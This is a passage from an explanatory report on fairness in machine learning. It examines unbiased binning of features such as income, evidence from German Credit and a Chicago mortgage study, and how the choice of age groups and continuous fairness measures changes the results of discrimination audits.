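| Cut after positions | Bin sizes | Largest minus smallest | Average change from four per bin |
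|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 12 | 6, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 6, 8, 14 | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 12, 14 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 8, 12, 14 | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 6 | 50% |

The first three solutions tie because the method uses only the largest and smallest bins. The last column shows what Asudeh and colleagues call the "price of fairness", and the first solution is clearly the best on this measure. The measure covers only bin sizes, not accuracy or approvals, and equal-sized bins have no special value for either.

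The theorem assumes a cut point can fall between any two people, but people of the same age have to share a bin. Among 1,000 adults, there are more than ten people of each age on average, so many candidate positions fall between people of the same age. The published algorithm doesn't exclude these positions. A designer could fix this by considering only the positions after the last person of each age.

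### Why an exact solution may not exist

Adding one person can make exact equality impossible. If one more red person joins the 16, the blue share becomes 8/17. Position k can then be a candidate only if 8k/17 is a whole number. The first such position is 17, the end of the data, so no unbiased binning with two or more bins exists.

The more important reason the lending example has no exact solution is that group B makes up more than half of the people below any cut point. Its share is 83% among people earning $5,000, 77% among those earning up to $15,000 and 70% among those earning up to $25,000, and it reaches 50% only when everyone is included. The same problem arises in any population where one group's share falls with every step up in income. If higher earners are also more likely to repay, such a population meets Kleinberg and Mullainathan's disadvantage condition. Income bins therefore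 can't all have the same mix when one group is consistently poorer than the other, which is the situation that motivates the method. In the example, the lowest possible bin bias is 20% with two bins and 27% with three.

With three or more groups, every group's running share has to match its overall share at the same position, which is much less likely.

Every bin can always have exactly the same mix of groups if a bin can combine separate intervals. Shahbazi, Sintos and Asudeh (2023) prove this in *FairHash* for hashmaps, which sort records into buckets for quick lookup. The order of the records doesn't matter in a hashmap, so a bucket can combine different parts of the range. In the lending example, the $5,000 earners could share a bucket with the $55,000 earners, the $15,000 earners with the $45,000 earners, and the $25,000 earners with the $35,000 earners. Each bucket would then contain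 equal numbers from both groups. But the average chance of repaying would be 0.65 in all three, so the lender couldn't use the buckets to predict who repays.

### Searching for the best bins

Asudeh and colleagues find the best unbiased binning with dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. For each candidate cut point and each number of bins, the program stores the best way to divide everyone up to that point into that many bins. In the toy example, the best way to split the lowest 12 people into two bins is to cut after position 6. To extend this to three bins ending at position 14, the program adds a bin for positions 13 and 14, then compares the result with the alternatives whose last bin starts earlier.

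The program can miss the best set of bins, although the paper describes its result as optimal, because it can discard a partial solution that it will need later. Suppose there are 44 people, half from each group, with candidate cut points at positions 6, 12, 24, 28 and 44, and the designer wants four bins. For the lowest 28 people, the program keeps bins of 12, 12 and 4 and discards bins of 6, 6 and 16, because the largest and smallest bins differ by 8 people in the first set and by 10 in the second. The last bin has 16 people, so the program ends with 12, 12, 4 and 16, a difference of 12. The discarded bins would have led to 6, 6, 16 and 16, a difference of 10. Such errors are probably small, and storing several partial solutions instead of one would prevent them.

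Because exact solutions often don't exist or have very uneven bins, Asudeh and colleagues also allow bin bias up to a chosen tolerance, ε. In the toy example, quantile bins have a bin bias of 25%. With a tolerance of 17%, cutting after positions 5, 8 and 12 gives bins of 5, 3, 4 and 4 people. The second bin is two thirds blue, just within the limit.

The candidate theorem no longer applies once there is a tolerance, so the dynamic program has to check every pair of positions, which took about an hour for 30,000 people. A divide-and-conquer search is much faster. It starts at the quantile cut point nearest the middle and moves outward until the mix of groups on each side of the cut is within the tolerance. Then it does the same within each side, until it has enough bins.

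Asudeh and colleagues prove that two neighbouring bins within the tolerance stay within it when merged, since the merged bin's share is an average of their shares. If a solution exists, merging its lower bins into one and its upper bins into another therefore gives a valid first cut. But the search can miss an existing solution, contrary to their conclusion that it always finds one. It takes the nearest valid cut, which may not be the one from that solution, and never goes back to try another. Suppose there are 20 people, half from each group, with candidate cuts after positions 10, 12, 14 and 20, and that the tolerance is zero. To make four bins, the search cuts after 10, finds no candidate inside the lower half and reports that the problem has no solution, although cutting after 10, 12 and 14 would have worked.

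A local search can then improve the result by trying cut points near the quantile ones, but it covers a limited range and would also miss the best solution for the 44 people.

### Feasibility on German Credit

Asudeh and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank loans that fairness researchers often use. They binned the size of the loan and compared men with women, usually with samples of 800 people and three bins. Quantile bins had a bin bias of about 8%, which rose to more than 10% with five bins. No exact solution existed in about a third of cases, and in nearly 60% with more bins. Some of these failures may be arithmetic accidents like the one with 17 people.

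Where exact solutions existed, the bins could be extremely uneven in size. The average change in bin size was sometimes above 100%, which with three bins means that one bin held more than five sixths of the people.

With a tolerance of 3%, every case had a solution, and the change in bin sizes was close to zero in most of them. At 1%, the change was still large. Asudeh and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance at which the change levels off, here about 3%. Chance alone produces differences of about that size. If a group makes up 30% of 800 people and loan size is unrelated to group, the group's share of any one of three equal-sized bins will typically differ from 30% by 2.3 percentage points. A 1% tolerance would therefore mostly move cut points to correct random variation.

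The results on COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, were similar with two racial groups. With three groups, more than 80% of cases had no exact solution. Allowing the 3% tolerance always produced a solution, but with five bins it changed the bin sizes by about 25% on average.

In artificial data, cut points that give every bin the same mix of groups become harder to find as the gap between the groups grows. Asudeh and colleagues drew values for two groups from bell curves with a standard deviation of 300. Quantile bins had almost no bias when the averages were the same, but the bias rose to as much as 27% as the averages moved apart. When the averages differed by 300, only one of 30 datasets had an exact solution.

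### Did better-mixed bins make predictions fairer?

To test the effect on decisions, Asudeh and colleagues divided age, loan size and loan duration into six quantile bins each. They trained a logistic regression to predict which loans were bad risks, then retrained it on bins with less bias. The table shows the results. F1 combines the share of bad risks the model identifies with the share of its bad-risk predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The paper reports the difference and the ratio of the two selection rates, and the last row is calculated from them.

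| | Quantile bins | 80% of the original bias | 60% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, women minus men | −0.0545 | −0.0180 | −0.0151 | −0.0048 |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Favourable predictions, men and women | 88% and 82% | 92% and 90% | 90% and 88% | 94% and 94% |

The gap between women and men almost disappears and accuracy rises slightly, but the model with the smallest gap classifies nearly every loan as good. Because 700 of the 1,000 loans in the dataset are good, a model that classified every loan as good would have an accuracy of about 0.70 and no gap.

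The unrounded accuracy of 0.7033 matches 211 correct predictions out of 300, and all the figures are consistent with a test set of 300 loans, 90 of them bad. On that assumption, the final model gave only about 20 warnings and caught 10 of the bad loans, while the model with quantile bins caught about 17. The final model would have approved 95% of the good loans and 89% of the bad ones.

The 60% column is better evidence for the method. By the same reasoning, that model caught 16 bad loans, about as many as the original, with fewer false alarms. The gap still fell from 5.5 points to 1.5. However, if a third of the 300 people were women, the original gap would amount to about five decisions and have a standard error of about 4 points, so even that gap could easily be chance.

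Asudeh and colleagues report the same pattern for a support vector machine, another type of classifier. In two of the three settings with reduced bias, its accuracy, F1 and group fairness figures are identical to those of the logistic regression, so the second classifier adds little independent support. They also used the least biased bins to train a logistic regression with a penalty for unequal selection rates. Its gap was −0.0079, slightly further from zero than the −0.0048 without the penalty, which is another sign that differences this small are noise. None of the tests used exact ages and loan sizes, so they can't show whether binning created any of the original gap.

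According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the borrowers' sex can't be recovered because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The "women" in the test therefore probably include many single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that many fairness papers have made the mistake of reading sex from this code, even years after the correction. The test still shows that the algorithm can mix two groups, but it can't show an effect on women. The loans also date from 1973 to 1975, and bad loans make up a far larger share of the sample than of the bank's lending.

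Asudeh and colleagues write that their method "cannot guarantee fairness in downstream models or analyses". One reason is that the bins of several variables can together reveal a person's group even if no single variable does. Suppose group A consists of young low earners and old high earners, and group B of old low earners and young high earners, in equal numbers. Every age bin and every income bin is evenly mixed, but age and income together identify everyone's group. The method also doesn't use the outcome, so it can't identify which cut points matter for a decision.

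They nonetheless call unbiased binning "necessary but not sufficient" for fairness. "Necessary" is too strong. In the lending example, two equal-frequency bins lead to the same approvals as exact incomes at cutoffs of 0.64 and 0.66, despite a bin bias of 20%.

### The Chicago mortgage study

Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) ran a larger test on real lending data in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, using 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area in 2023. Black applicants had an average income of $99,000, compared with $139,000 for white applicants. The researchers divided income and loan amount into five quantile bins, then used the divide-and-conquer search to reduce the differences between seven racial groups.

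| Variable | Bin bias, quantile bins | Lowest tolerance that worked | Average change in bin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9.63% | 8% | 29.4% |
| Loan amount | 7.65% | 6% | 23.5% |

For income, the search found no solution at 3%, 4% or 5%. It found one at 8%, a small improvement for a large change in the bins. At least 15% of applicants would have to change bins to make the bins equal again. The income bins also had a bin bias of 25% by sex, which mixing the racial groups lowered only to 21%.

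Rathod and colleagues rely on the claim that the search finds a solution whenever one exists. But the search can miss solutions, so bins within 3% might still exist.

They blame the failures on the number of groups, but the smallest groups can hardly be the cause. Only 171 applicants were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If all of them were in one bin of about 20,700 people, they would make up 0.8% of it instead of 0.2%, a difference far below the 3% tolerance. The difference would also be below the tolerance for the 281 applicants of two or more minority races and the 691 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. The difficulty must come mainly from the larger groups, whose incomes differ. A small group can therefore have no effect on bin bias, even if all its members are in the lowest bin. Asudeh and colleagues mention comparing the shares by division instead, which would reveal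 such cases.

Rathod and colleagues then looked for combinations of characteristics that often went with a denial. They found the same three combinations with the old bins and the new ones. All three included a high ratio of debt to income, and lenders had denied 67% of applicants with a high ratio. This result is weak evidence about how bins affect decisions, because the new cut points changed only income and loan amount, which weren't in the combinations, and the lenders had made their decisions without using either set of bins.

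The rule search could not have found a rule about Black applicants either, because it excluded any combination that covered less than 10% of the applications, and denied Black applicants made up only 6%. A better test of the method would be to train the same lending model on each set of bins and compare approvals by race.

### What equal mixes cost

The basic objection to unbiased binning is that it can remove information about repayment. A variable with the same mix of groups in every bin contains no information about group, so if one group repays less often because it earns less, some of the information about repayment is lost too. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the same conflict for group information value. LDA-XGB1 is designed to keep the cut points that predict repayment, whereas unbiased binning sets cut points without using repayment data.

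Zhao and Gordon (2019) formalize the objection in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They prove that if a model gives two groups the same selection rate, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates of good outcomes. In the lending example, 72.5% of group A and 57.5% of group B would repay. If the lender approves 65% of each group, it must wrongly refuse at least 7.5% of group A and wrongly approve at least 7.5% of group B. The two error rates add up to at least 15%, and no other shared selection rate can lower that minimum.

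This rules out perfect predictions, but it doesn't show how much an imperfect model loses. With exact incomes and a cutoff of 0.66, the lender makes errors on 29.5% of group A and 41.5% of group B, far above the minimum. With the three FairHash-style buckets, everyone has a score of 0.65, so at the 0.66 cutoff the lender refuses all 2,000 applicants and gives up an expected profit of $135,000. At a cutoff of 0.64, it approves them all, and 425 of group B's 1,000 borrowers would default.

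Equal mixes also can't satisfy every fairness measure at once. When groups have different rates of good outcomes, equal error rates leave a gap in selection rates, as in the example with 100 applicants from each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict. The only exception is a lender that approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate, because a group's selection rate then doesn't depend on how many of its members would repay. *Unbiased Binning* suggests that models trained on unbiased variables may meet several measures at once. The final German Credit model did, partly because it approved defaulters and repayers at nearly the same rate.

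Defenders of fairness constraints reply that the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is always some ideal version of the data for which the fairest model is also the most accurate. The same model can look less accurate when tested against biased records, so the conflict between fairness and accuracy can come from the records. But the proof doesn't show that the ideal data describe the real world.

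*ABCFair* (2024) offers some experimental support. It uses a dataset on school performance with two versions of the outcome, one biased and one not, and trains models on the biased version. Making the models fairer lowered their accuracy on the biased outcomes but raised it on the unbiased ones.

The reply is strongest when the outcome is somebody's judgement, such as a teacher's grade or a manager's rating. It is weaker for loan repayment, which a lender can observe, though only for the people it approves. Even if the default records are accurate, past discrimination may have caused the income gap behind the defaults. That could justify helping the poorer group, but doing so by hiding income differences has a serious drawback, since the lender can no longer find the members of that group who are likely to repay.

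Better information can sometimes avoid the conflict. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites research in which collecting more data made models both fairer and more accurate. For example, a lender could collect records of applicants' rent payments, which might identify reliable borrowers among people with low incomes.

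## When age is the protected attribute, do the chosen age groups change the audit?

In an audit for age discrimination, the cut points between age groups affect nobody's decision, but moving them can change the audit's result completely.

### One set of decisions, several results

Suppose a lender makes these decisions on 1,000 invented applications:

| Age | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
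|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 25–29 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 30–39 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 40–49 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 50–59 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 60–69 | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The largest gap in selection rates depends on how the auditor groups the applicants.

| Age groups | Selection rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40; 40 and over | 60%, 60% | 0 points |
| Under 30; 60 and over | 45%, 45% | 0 points |
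| Under 25; 25 and over | 30%, 63% | 33 points |
| Decades | 45%, 75%, 75%, 60%, 45% | 30 points |
| 25–59; everyone else | 69%, 40% | 29 points |

Splitting the ages at 40 shows no gap because each group mixes people the lender favours with people it doesn't. Even grouping by decade hides a difference among people in their twenties, whose overall rate is an average of 30% for some and 60% for others.

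In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in which people under 30 do as well as people over 60, but those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. They ask whether an auditor should use single years, a few broad classes, quantiles or everyday age bands, and they consider this a choice for society rather than a technical question. The law sometimes settles part of that choice, as US credit rules do by setting a threshold at age 62.

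### Why narrow groups exaggerate gaps

Since wide groups hide differences, an auditor might want to use the narrowest groups possible. But a small group's selection rate varies a lot by chance, and with more groups there are more chances for an extreme rate. Suppose a different lender approves each of 1,000 applicants with a probability of 60%, whatever their age. The true gap between any two age groups is zero, but the audit would on average find these gaps:

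| Equal-sized age groups | People in each | Average gap between highest and lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 15 points |
| 20 | 50 | 26 points |
| 50 | 20 | 48 points |

This lender would therefore look worse in an audit by single year of age than the first lender does in an audit by decade. The first lender's 30-point gap between decades is still good evidence of a difference, because five groups of 200 would rarely show such a large gap by chance. An auditor can check this by randomly shuffling the applicants' ages many times and recalculating the largest gap each time.

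Error rates are noisier still, because a true positive rate counts only the people who would repay. Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz (2018), in *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia*, tested classifiers that detect dementia from speech. They wanted the classifiers to ignore signs of normal ageing, so they measured how much error rates varied by age:

score = Σ |false positive rate of group − average| + Σ |false negative rate of group − average|

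On a dataset of about 400 speech samples, Zhu and colleagues' baseline classifier scored 0.17 with two age groups and 0.94 with five. The score is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of groups, but the average per group also rose, from 0.085 to 0.19. They say that anyone who reports the score must also give the number of groups.

They also found the five-group scores less stable, and suggest this is because each test had only about 16 samples per group. About half of those came from people with dementia, so each error rate was based on roughly eight samples. If the classifier had been equally likely to err at every age, at its overall rate of 23%, chance alone would have produced a five-group score of about 1. The score of 0.94 is therefore no evidence that the classifier treats age groups differently.

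### How researchers have cut age

Researchers have used very different age groups, sometimes on the same data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments from 142 papers on fair classification. Nine of the papers used Bank Marketing, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank, to predict which clients would open a term deposit. Among the papers that compared clients by age, there were three ways of splitting them into two groups. One compared clients aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older, as in the last row of the second table. Some papers compared clients by job or marital status instead, and the papers also used two versions of the data, so the nine had seven different set-ups in all.

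Simson and colleagues then trained 13 models under each set-up and ranked them. Rankings by F1, a measure of predictive performance, were similar across set-ups (average correlation 0.747), but rankings by equalized odds difference were not (average correlation 0.04). The fairest model in one set-up could therefore be among the least fair in another.

The age groups alone may not explain this result, because the set-ups also differed in other ways. Noise may have contributed too. The models' equalized odds differences typically spanned only 0.10, half the range of their F1 scores, so small random errors could easily have changed the models' ranking. Comparing rankings from repeated tests of the same set-up would show how much of the instability is noise.

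The choice of age groups can change which of two models looks fairer, even without noise. Suppose the invented lender has a second model that approves 57% of applicants under 40 and 62% of those aged 40 or over, with no differences inside those groups. With a split at 40, the second model has a gap of 5 points and looks worse than the first, which has none. With groups by decade, the second model still has a gap of 5 points, but the first has a gap of 30 and looks worse.

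The review found similar inconsistency for race. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, 38 discarded some racial groups and 20 merged them. Only one kept all six groups, and 53 ended up with two. Poor documentation makes such choices hard to check. Among 262 experiments that made predictions, 9% were reported in too little detail to identify the protected attributes, and for half it was unclear which inputs the model used. The review covers papers published up to 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices.

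### An early comparison of binary and continuous age

In *Fair Forests*, Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018) tested treating age as a number instead of two groups when it is the protected attribute. Earlier researchers had divided age at 25 in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank loans, and at 65 in a dataset of hospital patients. An ordinary decision tree chooses splits by how well they separate good outcomes from bad ones. Their tree subtracts a penalty from a split's score if it also separates people by age.

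They also defined maximum discrimination, or MaxD, as the largest gap in average prediction between people below and above an age threshold, across all possible thresholds. For the invented lender, MaxD is 33 points, with the threshold at 25. The table gives their results for single trees on German Credit.

| Age during training | Gap at 25 | MaxD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, split at 25 | 0.0082 | 0.0216 | 0.699 |
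| Continuous | 0.0047 | 0.0054 | 0.696 |

Protecting continuous age reduced the gap at every threshold, including 25, the only one the other tree was designed to protect. Raff and colleagues explain that a tree protecting only the split at 25 can still treat people aged 21 to 24, or 26 to 30, differently from others on the same side of it. This "border" discrimination can then carry over to new data.

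The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both trees gave nearly everyone the same prediction. The paper's fair random forests have an accuracy of 0.700 and no gap at any age, the same results as a model that calls every loan good. In predictions of the length of hospital stays, protecting continuous age gave a slightly higher MaxD than protecting two age groups, at 0.0007 against 0.0005 for single trees.

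MaxD also has weaknesses as an audit measure. A threshold near either end of the age range can leave only a few people on one side, so chance may produce the largest gap. Because MaxD compares the two sides of a single threshold, it can also understate a difference that affects people in the middle. The invented lender's approval rates for people aged 20–24 and people in their thirties differ by 45 points, but its MaxD is only 33 points.

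### Measures that need no age groups

Other measures use each person's exact age. The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or HGR, is the strongest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables in any way:

HGR = maximum over *f* and *g* of correlation(*f*(age), *g*(decision))

HGR is 0 if age and the decision are unrelated and 1 if one transformed variable perfectly predicts the other. Here *f*, the transformation applied to age, can give each of the six age ranges its own value, which makes HGR 0.31. An ordinary correlation would be close to zero because the approval rate rises and then falls with age.

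Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, identify three problems with HGR, the first of which is overfitting. If the lender records ages in days and no two applicants are the same age, *f* can map each age to that applicant's decision, and HGR is 1 even if the lender ignores age. Software avoids this by restricting *f* and *g*. One version uses a neural network. Another divides the range into a grid and smooths the data, so it still uses bins, which are now a software setting.

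HGR also ignores the size of an effect. If one lender's interest rates rise steadily from 5% at age 20 to 10% at age 70, and another's rise steadily from 5% to 5.1%, HGR is 1 for both. Finally, HGR counts every kind of relationship. If older applicants' loan offers vary more than younger applicants' but have the same average, HGR is above zero. An auditor who cares only about averages can't tell from HGR whether the averages differ.

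Generalized disparate impact, or GeDI, is the alternative that Giuliani and colleagues propose. The auditor chooses a type of curve, fits it to the decisions and measures how strongly the curve depends on age. For a straight line, the formula is

GeDI = |covariance(age, decision) / variance(age)|

This is the slope of the line, so it reflects the size of the effect. If age has only two values, 0 and 1, the slope equals the difference between the two groups' selection rates.

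GeDI detects only patterns that the chosen curve can fit. For the invented lender, with everyone's age placed near the middle of their range, the straight-line value is 0.001, or about one percentage point per decade. An auditor who used only this value would miss the low approval rates among the youngest and oldest applicants. A curve with an age-squared term fits the rise and fall, but the result is hard to interpret. GeDI then adds up the absolute values of the curve's coefficients, which depend on the age from which years are counted. The same curve gives the invented lender a GeDI of 0.069 when age is counted from birth and 0.0025 when it is counted from 45. GeDI also misses differences in spread, which HGR can detect.

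Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, start from a simpler measure called generalized demographic parity, or GDP:

GDP = average over people's ages of |average prediction at that age − overall average prediction|

With the six age ranges, the invented lender's GDP is 12 points. One unusual age affects GDP less than it affects the largest gap, but GDP can also understate serious harm to a small group. The lender approves people under 25 at half the overall rate, yet they contribute only 3 of the 12 points.

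GDP measures one model's predictions. Kong, Kim and Kim wanted a measure for a *representation*, meaning a set of numbers that software calculates from each person's record and that many later models can use as inputs. They compare representations using an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between two groups' averages that any function from a chosen set can find. Their measure, EIPM, averages this difference over ages:

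EIPM = average over people's ages of [maximum over functions *v* of |average of *v* at that age − overall average of *v*|]

If EIPM is zero and the set of functions is rich enough, any model that uses only the representation has a GDP of zero. A small EIPM limits how large GDP can be for models similar enough to the functions in the set. An organisation could therefore check a representation once instead of auditing every model built on it.

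The auditor still has to make two choices when using EIPM, one of which is the set of functions. Suppose the representation is just the invented lender's decision. A function that scores approval as 1 and refusal as 0 gives an EIPM of 0.12. If the set also includes a function that scores approval as 1 and refusal as −1, EIPM doubles to 0.24, although the decisions are the same.

The other choice is how much to smooth. Usually very few people have exactly the same age, so Kong, Kim and Kim estimate the average at each age from people of similar ages, giving more weight to the closest. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and it works much like the width of an age group. A bandwidth that mixes everyone under 40 would hide the lender's treatment of people under 25, while a very narrow one would bring back the noise of small groups. GDP and EIPM also do not account for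 who would repay, although Kong, Kim and Kim describe a version of their method that accounts for outcomes.

### Choosing the groups that reveal the most disparity

None of these continuous measures directly shows who is at a disadvantage. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, make this criticism of HGR and GeDI and propose FairGroups, which searches for the most revealing cut points. For a given number of groups, it maximises

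Σ (group's share of people) × (group's selection rate − overall selection rate)²

Weighting by size makes the method less likely to pick out a handful of people with an extreme rate. When the invented lender's applicants are split into two groups, the best cut point is age 25, with a score of 0.010. A split at 40 scores zero. For three groups, the best cut points are 25 and 60, which separate the favoured middle group from the youngest and oldest applicants.

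The researchers tested the method on skin tone, using 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They trained a model to predict whether human annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". They acknowledge that these labels are biased and say they used them only for illustration. Proprietary software measured skin tone as a continuous value, whereas the usual alternative, the Fitzpatrick scale, divides it into six types at fixed points.

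| Six groups chosen by | Score on CelebA | Score on a second set of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick scale | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| FairGroups, using CelebA | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| FairGroups, using the second set | – | 0.093 |

FairGroups was almost certain to score highest on CelebA, because it chose its cut points to maximise this score on those photographs. The second set, 26,906 photographs from FFHQ, is a better test. The CelebA cut points kept nearly all their advantage there, so overfitting seems small with this much data. However, the second set had no "attractive" labels, so the researchers used predictions from the same models instead. The test therefore shows that the groups carry over to new people, but it doesn't show whether they would suit a different model.

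Shilova and colleagues also used the groups to correct the model's predictions. HGR between skin tone and the predictions fell from 0.126 to 0.039 with these groups and to 0.095 with Fitzpatrick groups. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to about 78% in both cases.

Overfitting is a greater danger in an audit of 1,000 loans than in one of 84,602 photographs. An auditor who tries dozens of age thresholds will often find one where the selection rates differ significantly, even if the lender ignores age, because the usual test is valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. "Optimal" cut points for predictors have the same problem. The auditor can avoid it by choosing the threshold on half of the records and measuring the gap on the other half.

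The auditor also has to choose the number of groups, and can't use the score to do it, because dividing a group never lowers the score. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues leave finding the best number for future work.

### Reporting several groupings

Since no single grouping is safe, an auditor can publish a table of narrow age ranges with the number of people in each, so that readers can combine them in other ways. The rates also need confidence intervals, and Simson and colleagues call for fairness measures that show the uncertainty for small groups. For the 100 invented applicants under 25, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%, well below the 63% for everyone else. Single years of age would be too narrow here, because the interval for a year with 20 applicants would extend about 21 points either way.

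The auditor can report the gap for a few groupings chosen before seeing the decisions, such as decades and any age threshold in the relevant law. If the auditor chooses a grouping afterwards, with FairGroups or by eye, they need to disclose that and test the grouping on separate records. A continuous measure is a useful addition if the auditor also states its settings, such as the type of curve or the bandwidth.

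Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the measured size of any one gap. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for making numerical predictions fairer on three real datasets and one synthetic one. They measured the difference between two groups' predictions by sorting the predictions into 20, 50 or 100 fixed-width bins, or into 50 quantile bins. Finer grids raised the measured disparity but didn't change the ranking of the methods. The increase was especially large for total variation, which adds up the differences between the groups' shares of each bin.

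Those grids divided the predictions into bins, not the ages, and the protected attributes had only two groups, such as men and women. So the result doesn't show that rankings would stay the same if the age groups changed, and both the Bank Marketing experiment and the invented lender's two models suggest that they may not. An auditor recommending one of two models as fairer should check that it is fairer under each of the age groupings in the report.
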